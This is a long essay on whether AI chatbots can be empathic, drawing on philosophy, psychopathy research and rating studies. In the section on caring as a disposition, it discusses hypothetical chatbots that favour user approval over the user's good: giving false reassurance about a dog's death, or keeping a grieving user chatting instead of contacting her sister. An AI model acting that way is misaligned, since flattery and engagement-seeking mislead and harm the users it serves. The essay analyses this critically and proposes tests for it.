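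Yet they then deny that the person giving empathy needs any particular qualitative state, meaning a state that feels like something to be in. They require instead that the clinician follow the patient's emotional shifts attentively and want to help. They think AI lacks the agency to do this, so its replies suit a patient only by accident. "Accident" seems the wrong word for a system whose developers trained it on people's reactions to its replies. If such a reply comforts someone, that is no more accidental than a tested drug relieving pain. One can still object that the system isn't trying to help, but that objection concerns motive rather than feeling. Montemayor and colleagues even say that a conscious non-organic machine would fail their test because it would lack the right motivation.

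So the most developed version of the case doesn't depend on whether AI can feel. Kreitmair's (2025) objection in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* doesn't either. She argues that chatbots can't offer patients mutual recognition, which she considers more fundamental than empathy.

### Does the feeling have to match?

Empathy is usually taken to include cognitive empathy, which doesn't require a matching feeling. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a research review, points out that people who deny that AI can be empathic because it can't feel are applying a stricter standard than medicine usually does. Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, quote an influential medical definition by Mohammadreza Hojat and his colleagues, which says that empathy is mainly understanding a patient's experiences, rather than feeling them,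 together with an ability to communicate that understanding. A chatbot could plausibly meet those conditions. But the definition also requires an intention to help, so prediction alone wouldn't satisfy it.

A defender of the strict view can reply that "cognitive empathy" is a misleading name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* raises this doubt with the example of someone who knows that a woman has been diagnosed with depression and infers from general knowledge of the illness that she is sad. This would count as cognitive empathy, but people tend to associate empathy with knowing "from the inside" how someone feels. The taxonomy records how researchers use the word "empathy" but can't show that this use is right.

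A better reason to doubt that the feelings must match comes from the psychologist Martin Hoffman. He counts it as empathy when an adult feels sad watching a child play happily, because the adult knows the child has a serious illness and the child doesn't. The adult's sadness suits the child's situation better than the adult's own. If Hoffman is right, empathy requires a feeling that is appropriate to the other person's circumstances, whether or not the other person shares it.

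Hoffman's version still excludes systems without feelings, but it makes prediction more important. The adult's sadness counts as empathy only if we assume the child would also be sad after understanding the diagnosis, and that assumption is a prediction about how news would affect a listener.

### Three accounts of understanding other people

Whether a system could know what someone feels "from the inside" depends on how people manage it. Philosophers have three main accounts.

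According to the "theory theory", people have a body of mostly tacit knowledge about how minds work and draw inferences from it. They know that people love their dogs and that losing something loved causes grief, so they conclude that the owner is grieving. A predictive listener model can fit this account fairly easily, whether a psychologist wrote it or a neural network learned it. If a friend understands the owner this way, the friend and the chatbot are doing the same kind of thing, though one may be more accurate than the other.

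Simulation theorists such as Alvin Goldman think people use their own minds as a model of other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player predicting her opponent's move. She imagines being in the opponent's position, decides what she would play, and attributes that move to the opponent. She doesn't need a general theory of chess players. Similarly, someone whose friend has lost a dog could imagine losing their own dog, let their emotions respond, and attribute the resulting emotion to the friend. If empathy works like this, a system without emotions seems to have nothing to simulate them with.

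The answer depends largely on what counts as a simulation. Under Goldman's 2006 definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other and fulfils one of its functions by doing so. A state inside a chatbot that resembled grief in the right respects might then qualify, if it was a mental state at all. Susan Hurley objected that this definition is too broad. The encyclopedia illustrates her objection with "Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner", who pictures a yellow banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her image resembles what someone looking at a banana sees, but she produced it by applying a theory. Hurley therefore requires reuse, so Rosanna would have to simulate someone's seeing with the mechanism she herself sees with.

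A listener model that predicts grief from information about grief is much like Rosanna, so it doesn't simulate the owner by Hurley's definition. In the encyclopedia's explanation of that definition, a mechanism is a type of physical structure, such as a part of the brain. If that is taken literally, no ordinary computer could simulate a person's grief, whatever software it ran.

Hardware aside, Claude appears to reuse the same machinery for itself and others, because it represents its own emotional tone with the same internal directions as any other speaker's. But the order is the opposite of ours. People have emotions first and then use the same machinery to understand others, whereas a language model first learns to represent other people's emotions, and the assistant it later plays uses those representations.

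Defenders of direct perception, including Dan Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher, think both accounts make our understanding of other people too indirect. Gallagher (2008), in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, argues that we often don't need to add theory or simulation to perception. Krueger, in *Direct Social Perception*, says he sees his partner's sadness in her slumped shoulders, furrowed brow and quiet speech, without inferring it.

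A chatbot that receives only text can't see a grieving person's shoulders. Neither can a friend who gets the news by text message, so either people can perceive grief in written words or the friend must recognize it some other way. A system with a camera would have suitable input, but on this account empathy is a kind of experience of another person, and a system can classify an image without experiencing anything. A predictive model can therefore have empathy in this sense only if it is conscious.

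But the same account is a problem for the view that empathy requires a matching feeling. Philosophers in this tradition deny that observers have to recreate the other person's state, and Krueger could see that his partner was sad without becoming sad himself. *Direct perception and simulation*, a paper on the philosopher Edith Stein, notes that this camp and the simulation theorists both make "empathy" central. Philosophers who agree that empathy is more than inference from a theory still disagree about whether it involves sharing a feeling.

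### What functional emotions add

Saying that an AI system has no feelings could mean that it experiences nothing, or that it has no states that function as emotions do. Evidence from at least one model now counts against the second claim. Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion and are caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. In their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering with these representations changed the model's stated preferences as well as its tone. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to talk of a laptop's "memory", a word people use because the laptop stores and retrieves pictures, without supposing that it reminisces.

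Functional emotions could strengthen the case for empathy because, for Montemayor and colleagues, resonance serves to direct attention to what matters to the patient. If the owner's message puts a chatbot into a state that makes certain details more prominent and a gentle reply more likely, that state partly serves the same function. The steering experiments show that emotion representations influence what the model writes, but not that they direct its attention to what matters to a particular user.

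The state may also be the wrong kind for strict empathy, because it mostly reflects the tone of Claude's coming reply. De Vignemont and Singer require the empathizer's state to match the other person's, so a model that responds to panic with calm concern has something closer to functional sympathy than to functional empathy in their sense.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't infer that Claude experiences anything, and they have good reasons. These representations help a model predict text whether or not it feels anything. The researchers compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character, and a novelist can write convincingly about a character's despair without feeling it. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that the mechanisms may be quite unlike those in the brain, and they found no lasting emotional state in the assistant.

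None of this shows that Claude has no experiences. Rust goes a little too far when she concludes, from the lack of evidence that Claude has feelings, that something like emotions can exist without them. Her conclusion requires that Claude has no feelings, and a lack of evidence doesn't establish that.

Functional emotions do make the argument against AI empathy harder to defend, though. Its defenders can no longer rely on the claim that nothing in the machine plays the part of an emotion. They have to say that empathy requires a *felt* emotion and explain what the feeling adds.

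### Prediction with a life behind it

A common reply is that human empathy is prediction too. When someone's dog dies, a friend who asks what the dog was like, and doesn't suggest getting another one, has also predicted how each remark would affect the owner. If so, "only predicting" is not an objection to calling a chatbot empathetic.

The usual answer is that people base their predictions on different things than a chatbot does. They have bodies, have lost things themselves, and will lose more. *Why care resists coding* describes care as an embodied practice grounded in mutual vulnerability, which today's medical AI can't share. K. G. and Joseph object that artificial empathy replaces shared vulnerability with a predictive performance. These are real differences between a friend and a chatbot, but neither paper shows that they make the friend's predictions better.

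A thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson helps to separate predicting people's feelings from knowing what those feelings are like. Mary is a neuroscientist who has grown up in a black and white room. She is supposed to know all the science of colour vision but not what it feels like to see red. Similarly, a system that has never felt anything might know everything about grief except what it feels like. Mary might still predict accurately what people will say when they see a sunset.

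People are often in Mary's position too. The philosopher Laurie Paul has argued that non-parents can't grasp what being a parent is like, and so can't choose rationally whether to become one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on empathy reports more hopeful views, in which understanding comes in degrees and people can improve theirs by listening to testimony and building on simpler experiences of their own. A friend who has never had a dog can partly understand the owner's grief by asking questions and thinking about losing a grandmother.

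Language models are trained on far more testimony about grief than any friend has heard or read. But the optimists' method also needs some experience to build on, and a model with none may have only the descriptions. This seems to be the strongest form of the point about lived experience. It supports the claim that a chatbot doesn't know what the owner's grief is like, but it doesn't settle how well the chatbot can choose its words.

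Experience can also mislead. Someone who was devastated when their own dog died may assume that this owner is devastated too. Montemayor and colleagues themselves insist that empathy isn't a matter of imagining how *you* would feel. Strong feelings can also become what psychologists call personal distress, in which someone else's suffering mainly makes the observer feel bad for themselves. A friend in that state may change the subject when the owner wants to talk.

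### A word or an ability?

Suppose a chatbot that only predicts would send any owner the same reply as a friend who feels, whatever the situation. A dispute over whether to call both of them empathic would then be about what the word means.

Calling software empathic can still do harm. Montemayor and colleagues accept that people may benefit from software that comments on their emotions, but would rather call it something like "AI feedback on emotions". They fear the label "empathic" will mislead the public and lower what patients expect from people, at a time when health systems are short of money for human care. This worry is reasonable and would remain even if the software's predictions were perfect.

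The dispute is about an ability only if a friend who feels and a system that doesn't would treat a bereaved owner differently in at least one case. Simulation theory holds that someone who responds with their own emotions needs less stored information about the situation, which suggests where to look for such a case. Suppose the owner writes a long message about the vet's bill and what to do with the dog's leftover food, and mentions in passing that the alarm for the dog's tablet went off at 3 a.m. again. A friend who once nursed a dying parent may feel a jolt on reading about the alarm and ask about those nights. A system that relies on what usually comforts bereaved owners might explain the bill and offer condolences.

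A good language model may well notice the alarm too, since many people have written about nights like that. Any advantage of feeling should be largest for experiences that people rarely write about. Feeling could also be a disadvantage, because the friend may want to talk about the nights even when the owner needs help with the bill.

Researchers could test this by asking many owners which detail of their message they had most wanted someone to notice. They could then compare how often people who had been through a similar loss, people who hadn't, and language models picked out that detail. If the models did as well as the people with a similar loss, then feeling isn't the only thing that can direct attention to what matters.

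Accurate predictions also make no difference if the owner asks, "Are you sad about him too?" A friend who is sad can truthfully say yes. A system that feels nothing may predict just as accurately that a yes would be comforting, but its yes would be false. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* says the same of any reply in which an AI system seems to share an emotion. An honest system has to say something else and find another way to comfort the owner, which may not be enough for some people. Schaich Borg and Read report the view that patients in mental health therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness must sense real and appropriate feelings in the person who cares for them.

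## Can there be empathy without caring?

A con artist reads a stranger's post about a dog that died that morning. He works out that the owner feels guilty for calling the vet too late, and predicts that she would pay a lot to hear that the dog forgives her. He writes to her, claiming to be an animal medium. He is excellent at inferring her state and predicting how his words will affect her, perhaps better than her friends are, but few people would call him empathic. The obvious reason is that he doesn't care what happens to her.

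If that is the right reason, accurate prediction isn't enough for a chatbot either. The chatbot would also need empathic concern, whether or not it shares the owner's grief.

### What research on psychopathy shows

Psychopathy is a cluster of lasting personality traits that includes shallow emotions, manipulativeness and self-centredness. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* describes a common theory that psychopathic people lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy. This would explain how they can charm and manipulate people whose suffering doesn't move them.

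In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (Utanğaç and Lander, 2026), 227 adults from the general population looked at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations, chose the correct emotion from four options, and rated how much they empathised with each person. Those with more psychopathic traits reported less empathy but were no worse at naming the emotions. The link with lower empathy is partly circular, because the psychopathy questionnaire also measures emotional responsiveness to others. The naming task wasn't very reliable, so it may have missed a real difference in ability. But *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* also found almost no relationship (*r* = 0.09) between prisoners' psychopathy and their ability to read mental states from photographs of eyes.

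Larger reviews complicate the theory. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering more than 142,000 people. The table shows how many standard deviations below the comparison groups each kind of sample scored.

| Sample | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in psychopathy | 0.22 lower | 0.40 lower |
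| Antisocial groups | 0.43 lower | 0.11 lower |

So on average, psychopathic people have some difficulty understanding others, and more difficulty sharing others' feelings. A 2025 review by the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and others, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, casts doubt on even the difficulty with sharing feelings. It covered 66 studies that used the standard psychopathy checklist, mostly with offenders, and found that 89% of the 1,672 reported effects were not statistically significant. Small studies can easily miss a real difference, but the share of null results was even larger in the studies with enough participants to detect one.

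The psychopath who reads minds perfectly and feels nothing is therefore mostly fictional, but the case for separating prediction from concern doesn't depend on him. In Campos and colleagues' results, one group is worse at understanding and the other is worse at sharing, which would be hard to explain if the two were a single ability. Most of this research measures shared feeling rather than concern, and the trickster might even share some of the owner's grief while he writes out her bill. The results therefore don't directly show that someone can predict feelings without caring.

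Some of the difference may also lie in how much people empathise unprompted. Utanğaç and Lander describe research in which psychopathic offenders seeing other people's emotions showed less spontaneous activity than controls in brain regions linked to empathy, but similar activity when told to empathise. But instructions don't always work. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners and concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in those with psychopathy.

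### Is a chatbot like a psychopath?

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science Robotics* that current approaches to artificial empathy focus on understanding and performance, leave out affect, and so promote "sociopathic behaviors". They propose making AI systems artificially vulnerable, so that the systems have something of their own at stake.

The comparison with psychopathy is right that a system that predicts reactions well, but has nothing in it that favours the listener's good, has no reason to avoid a hurtful reply that serves some other purpose. But psychopathic people are dangerous because of what they want. A person who lacks concern for others still has self-interest, and the trickster wants the owner's money. A language model doesn't need money, and it need not have any interests that compete with the listener's. Its training determines which replies it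 tends to choose, and developers can train it to favour the listener's good, her approval or the number of minutes she spends in the app.

A conversational AI may be more like a call-centre worker reading from a script than like the trickster. Whether the caller gets help depends mostly on what the script's author wanted, and the worker may have no wish to exploit the caller. Any selfish aims may belong to the company, which can use the AI's predictions against the listener as the trickster does. Training can also produce tendencies that nobody intended, so developers have to check whether the system has selfish aims.

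This makes the proposed remedy look risky. A vulnerable system might take loss more seriously, but it would also have something to protect. Someone who is terrified of being left alone may discourage a grieving friend from seeing other people. If developers built a chatbot that could lose something when a user stopped talking to it, they would give it a motive to keep the user talking, which an ordinary chatbot may lack.

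### Concern without shared feeling

The comparison also assumes that someone who doesn't share a feeling won't care about it. The psychologist Paul Bloom disputes this in the book *Against Empathy*. *Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022) summarises his view that empathy is capricious, appeals to narrow prejudices, muddles people's judgement and often leads to cruelty. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", a more distanced concern for other people's welfare.

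Suppose a man has two bereaved friends. One cries on the phone, and the other, who is in worse trouble, sends short, cheerful messages. If he visits the friend whose pain he feels more, he will spend the evening with the first. A vet who has put down a thousand dogs may feel very little during the next appointment and still stay an extra half hour with the owner, who is too upset to drive.

If Bloom is right, concern doesn't require a matching feeling. But it still requires a motive, such as the vet's wish for the owner to get home safely, so a system would need something that functions as a motive.

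### Perry's argument from cost and choice

The neuroscientist Anat Perry thinks AI empathy lacks something else. She set out her argument in a short 2023 article, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, and restated it with three colleagues in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Empathy costs people time and emotional effort, and they often avoid it.
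2. They therefore choose whom to give it to, and tend to choose people who are close to them.
3. So when someone does empathise, the recipient learns that they matter to that person.
4. An AI system's reply costs it nothing, and it would reply just as warmly to anyone.
5. So its reply can't tell the recipient that they matter.

Some invented numbers make the step from 3 to 5 clearer. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague cares about her, and he sends her a long, thoughtful message about the dog. If 40% of colleagues who cared would write such a message, and only 5% of those who didn't, the chance that he cares rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.025), or about 89%. A chatbot sends a thoughtful message to everyone who reports a dead dog. The message is equally likely whoever the owner is, so it doesn't change her estimate of her importance.

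In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry argues that genuine human empathy changes what people expect about future closeness and commitment, and that it does this less well once it takes little effort or is automated or outsourced. On this account, the listener is making predictions too. The colleague who wrote tonight is more likely to help her move house next year. The chatbot will probably be available next year as well, but she learned nothing new about that from its reply.

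Some evidence suggests that recipients think about effort. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, reports experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, whose title states its main result, also reports that recipients pay attention to how much effort went into a response.

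Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) object in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that a parent's empathy is valuable to a child even if the child doubts that it is genuine, so its value can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. That seems right, but the parent's empathy also takes time and effort, so the example doesn't show that empathy is as valuable when it takes neither. They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. The people they hugged would hardly value the hugs less because of that belief. But someone who believes that empathy is unlimited still has limited time and can still decline to hug a stranger.

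Their most interesting suggestion is a personalised system that treats one user as more important than anyone else. Such a system could remember the dog's name and the 3 a.m. tablets. Yet the owner would know that if her neighbour had opened the account, the system would treat the neighbour as most important instead. It is hard to say whether that would bother her, since a baby doesn't earn its parents' devotion either.

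A more serious difficulty for Perry's argument is that people can put effort into comforting someone without having singled that person out. A good night nurse works hard to comfort whoever is in the bed. Her patients learn little about their own importance to her, because she would do the same for the next one, but they do learn something about her. Perry's argument shows that a chatbot's reply can't be evidence of a special bond. It doesn't show that the reply isn't aimed at the owner's good, because effort is only a sign of caring, and some people care without much effort.

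### The case for an unlimited supply

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), argue for empathic AI on the grounds that human empathy is scarce. Bloom and his three co-authors had previously disagreed with one another about whether empathy is a good thing. In *The Anti-Anti Approach* (2024), Inzlicht says the article was less a celebration of AI than a defence against critiques that Perry was the first to make.

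They argue that human empathy looks worse when one considers who goes without it. People tire of empathising and avoid it with strangers. They empathise more readily with members of their own ethnic or religious group, and may break rules of fairness to benefit a person they feel for. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* adds that healthcare workers may hold back empathy to avoid burning out. Being selective with empathy makes a friend's attention meaningful, but it also leaves other people with nobody to talk to.

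Inzlicht and colleagues report that ChatGPT showed none of these failings. It expressed empathy for strangers and for different groups equally, didn't tire over time, and cited norms of fairness when they prompted it to favour someone. The evidence is weak because it comes from their own informal prompts. A system that endorses fairness when asked may still treat people unequally, as GPT-4 did in Cuadra and colleagues' tests. The claim about tiredness is more secure because a model doesn't need rest, though its replies can still get worse over a long conversation.

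They deliberately leave aside whether AI empathy is real and ask only whether it helps, so their article doesn't refute Perry. They concede that recipients may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them. But they compare a chatbot's effortless attention with what the person would otherwise have. For an owner whose friends are asleep, or who has no friends, that may be nothing.

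A chatbot's effortless attention could also change what people expect of each other. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who are used to tireless empathy will find human empathy grudging, and that they may leave comforting friends to AI and get worse at it themselves. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* more confidently predicts that people will stop asking one another for empathy and stop giving it. If so, the comparison with "nothing" would favour chatbots less over time, because they would be part of the reason nobody else was there.

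### Caring as a disposition

Perry and her critics both leave open what it would take for a system to care. One answer is that a system cares if it is reliably disposed to choose what is good for the listener, even when that means losing the listener's approval. This answer doesn't depend on whether the system feels anything.

In the scoring scheme for replies, this is a claim about *V*, the value that the system gives to each outcome. In the simplest case,

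*V* = *w* · *G* + (1 − *w*) · *A*

where *G* is how good the outcome is for the listener, *A* is how much the listener approves of the reply, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Most of the time the kind reply is also the popular one, so a system with *w* = 0 and a system with *w* = 1 will both send it. Only cases where *G* and *A* conflict can tell them apart.

Suppose the dog died after eating chocolate that its owner had left out. She has a second dog at home, and writes, "It couldn't have been the chocolate, could it?" Later that night she wants to keep chatting until morning, although her sister has offered to come over. The points in the table are invented.

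| Reply | *G* | *A* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, these things just happen." | 4 | 9 | 9 − 5*w* |
| "It may have been. Is there any your other dog could reach?" | 8 | 6 | 6 + 2*w* |
| Keep chatting | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4*w* |
| Suggest that she ring her sister | 7 | 3 | 3 + 4*w* |

A system would choose the honest answer about the chocolate if *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43, but would choose the suggestion about the sister only if *w* is above 0.75. A system that is honest about the chocolate but chats until dawn therefore behaves as if *w* were between these values. Few systems will contain such a number, but with enough cases like these, researchers could estimate how much approval a system gives up for a listener's good.

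Researchers would also have to separate bad aims from bad predictions. A system might keep the owner chatting because it wrongly predicts that her sister would upset her. Researchers could prompt it, in a separate conversation, to predict how each reply would affect her. If it predicts that her sister would help but still keeps her chatting, the problem is probably its aim. This test is informative but not conclusive, because the prediction the system gives when prompted may not be the one that shapes its replies.

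Researchers would need more tests to show that the system's behaviour is "stable". They could leave out any instruction to be caring, since the offenders responded normally only when told to empathise. They could also check whether the system still mentions the chocolate after two hours of friendly conversation, when the user is rude, or when the company's instructions encourage longer chats.

The hardest part is measuring *G*. The owner's reaction in the moment is *A*, so it can't also serve as the measure of *G*. Better measures would be her own judgement a month later and facts such as whether the second dog is alive. *G* also has to give weight to what the owner has decided for herself, because a system could have a perfectly stable disposition and still be overbearing, for example by sending everyone to bed "for their own good".

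The proposed tests measure whether a system's choices keep serving a particular person's good in situations nobody planned for. A smoke alarm has a stable disposition to protect people without caring about them, but it does only one thing in response to smoke. People who think that caring must be felt can call what the tests measure "reliable benevolence" instead, and the tests would still be worth running.

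### Emotions that a caring listener wouldn't soothe

A system could fail the listener by aiming to comfort her rather than to do her good. Curry and Cercas Curry base their case against empathetic chatbots on this point. They argue that people learn what they value through their emotions, which also move them to act. If a boss passes over the best candidate because of her gender, a colleague's anger makes the injustice clear and may lead the colleague to write a letter of complaint. A chatbot that calms the colleague removes the motive to complain while the injustice remains, so they call such a system an "emotional pacifier".

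Validating an emotion can be a mistake too, since it gives the emotion a false appearance of being justified. They list four ways in which an emotion can go wrong:

- It may not fit its object, like pride in a nephew's exam results when the nephew cheated.
- It may rest on bad reasons, like a fear of tsunamis because they supposedly cause genetic mutations.
- It may be unwise, like showing anger to someone with a gun.
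- It may be morally objectionable, like pleasure in another person's pain.

A friend also considers character, and might encourage anger in someone who never stands up for herself but discourage pride in someone arrogant. Curry and Cercas Curry think conversational AI lacks the understanding and the values to make such judgements, and conclude that it should not try to regulate people's emotions. They acknowledge that validation may help in psychotherapy and education.

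The best reply to this objection is that a chatbot can't avoid affecting how a user feels. Suppose the owner writes that the vet gave her dog ten times the correct dose. A sympathetic answer, a cold one and a list of complaint procedures would all affect her anger, so what matters is whether the system handles it well. It can say that anger makes sense if the dose was wrong, ask what is in the vet's notes, and offer to help with the complaint. This doesn't soothe her anger or confirm her version of events.

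This reply accepts most of Curry and Cercas Curry's argument. A system trained like HappyBot, to make the user's next message more positive, would tend to calm the owner down, and they are right to object to that. Their claim that AI can't judge whether an emotion is warranted is less convincing as a matter of principle. Researchers can test it by giving a system pairs of cases that differ only in whether the vet really made a mistake. The system gets only the owner's side, but so does a friend on the phone. In an earlier version of the paper, Curry and Cercas Curry answer that a failing isn't permissible in a machine just because people have it too. That is true, but if the system has to respond somehow, comparing it with people is still a reasonable way to set the standard.

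Friends differ in how they respond to anger, so one friend's habit of smoothing things over does limited damage. But if millions of people complain about bosses and vets to the same chatbot, its slight preference for calm could keep many of them from writing justified complaints.

### Does it matter that developers installed the disposition?

If a chatbot reliably chooses what is good for the owner, someone trained it to. That alone doesn't seem to rule out caring, because a disposition can be real whatever its origin. Nobody chooses the temperament they are born with or the parents who teach them to share, and a nurse who learned her bedside manner on a course can still be kind.

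The developer's reasons also matter in practice, because a company that makes a model honest to please users has a reason to remove that honesty wherever users dislike it. Tests that put a listener's good in conflict with their approval would therefore also reveal something about the developer.

The origin of a chatbot's disposition also affects who is to blame. Curry and Cercas Curry note that a person who wrongly calms or inflames someone else is morally responsible for the consequences, and ask who is responsible when a chatbot does it. If developers installed the disposition, they bear much of the responsibility.

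Developers can also change a chatbot's character. A friend's character usually changes slowly enough for other people to notice, but a company can replace a chatbot overnight with a retrained model under the same name. A user who trusted the chatbot in March therefore can't assume that it will still tell her the truth in April.

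## Is it enough that people feel understood?

A dog owner who felt better after a chatbot's reply about her dog may not care whether the chatbot feels anything or wants anything for her. Some psychologists think she is right not to care. In their view, empathy lies in the exchange and succeeds if the recipient feels understood and is better off for it. Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht describe this "recipient-focused perspective" in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

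The view is easy to test, because people can report whether they feel understood, while nobody can yet check whether a chatbot has feelings. But a person can feel understood without being better off. The owner may feel understood at midnight and be just as lonely a month later. Most experiments measure only whether a reply seems empathic, and many don't ask the person it was written for.

### Blind ratings of medical replies

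The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), a review in the British Medical Bulletin, covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots' replies to patients with those of health professionals. In 13 of the 15, raters judged a chatbot significantly more empathic. The other two studies were both about dermatology.

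The reviewers could pool the results of 13 studies (not exactly the same 13), all of which used versions of ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT's replies were rated 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals' (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This means that a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would have about a 73% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen reply from a professional.

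That average is a poor guide to any particular clinic, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. The table gives some examples.

| Who wrote the human replies | Chatbot | Chatbot's lead (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| Doctors answering strangers on Reddit | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| Mental health professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 |
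| Clinic staff answering their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

The doctors on Reddit were giving free advice to people they would never meet, so they may not have tried very hard to sound kind. Professionals answered their own patients with access to their records in only two of the 15 studies, and ChatGPT did relatively badly in both. Only the study of neurologists used a validated empathy questionnaire, and it found a very small difference. Most of the others asked for a single rating. These studies differ in too many other ways to show that context or better measurement removes the advantage, but they are a reason not to assume that 0.87 applies to a patient's own doctor.

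Length matters too. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies got higher empathy ratings than replies from surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies weren't rated significantly differently from the human ones.

The raters judged only text, so a doctor's voice or nod couldn't affect the ratings. None of the raters was the patient who had asked the question. They were clinicians, students, or patients reading someone else's correspondence. The choice of rater can change the result. In a study of questions about lupus, rheumatologists rated ChatGPT's Chinese answers as clearly more empathic than the human ones, while patients saw no significant difference. For the English answers, only the patients saw a difference.

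A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), also reports that chatbots' replies were generally at least as empathic as physicians'. But it includes some of the same studies, so it adds little independent support.

### Language models as judges

Having people rate thousands of replies is expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model instead, as the Tencent team did when they trained a chatbot on a simulated user's emotion scores. A chatbot trained this way can learn the rating model's mistakes, so the quality of the ratings matters.

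In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, researchers had three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rate 200 conversations in which one person supports another. They used four rating schemes, which together covered 21 aspects of the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.60, and the crowdworkers' was 0.33. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the researchers compared its ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings but compared each expert's ratings with those of a single other expert, which are more erratic.

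The model did best on what is visible in the text. Its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which mostly means spotting questions, but only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. The experts' agreement with one another on dismissal ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Training a chatbot on this model's scores would reliably reward it for asking questions but very unreliably penalize it for dismissing emotions.

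People also find dismissal hard to recognise. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", experts found this dismissive because it treats a particular person's trouble as everybody's. One of four crowdworkers agreed. The others variously marked it as validating, showing understanding and encouraging the person to say more.

A model that imitates experts well may be a poor guide to how recipients feel, because recipients' own ratings agree less with experts' ratings than with crowdworkers'. This is another problem for anyone who thinks the recipient's experience is what counts. The researchers suspect that recipients and crowdworkers agree partly because both give generous scores. Even so, somebody has to decide whether an expert can overrule a person who says they felt understood.

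### The effect of an AI label

Asking recipients directly avoids some of these difficulties. In an early experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, participants described a complex situation they were dealing with, received a reply, and reported how heard they felt. The researchers separately varied who wrote the reply and who participants thought had written it. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by people, but participants felt less heard if they thought a reply came from AI.

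Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, studied the label in much more detail, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed that an AI system was writing theirs, and others believed that another participant was.

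People rated a reply as more empathic when they thought a person had written it. Among 725 participants, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations, so a random participant who thought a person had written the reply would have about a 60% chance of rating it higher than a random participant from the other group. The difference was slightly larger (0.43) for how much mutual warmth, trust and uplift participants felt. Across the nine studies, the human label also led to more positive and fewer negative emotions. The results held across different language models, reply lengths and delays.

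Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study at Stanford with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a difference of 0.47 among 272 participants. The replication was a class project and wasn't peer-reviewed, but it suggests the original result wasn't due to chance.

Similarly, in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathic, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought a human had written it than when they thought AI had. The label "human + AI" reduced ratings just as much as "AI" alone. A doctor who checks a chatbot's draft may therefore get little credit for doing so.

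Labeling replies as AI-written doesn't always cancel out their advantage. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which had 556 participants, observers still rated AI replies as more compassionate when they knew who had written them. But these participants were again onlookers, rating replies to other people's troubles.

### Choosing who replies

In most of these experiments, researchers decided who got a reply from AI, but Wenger and colleagues let people choose. In their first three studies, participants read about an event, usually a sad one, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. After imagining themselves in the situation, they chose between a deck of cards labelled "HUMAN" and one labelled "AI". They then read and rated a reply that really came from the source they had chosen. Each participant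 did this 16 or 20 times.

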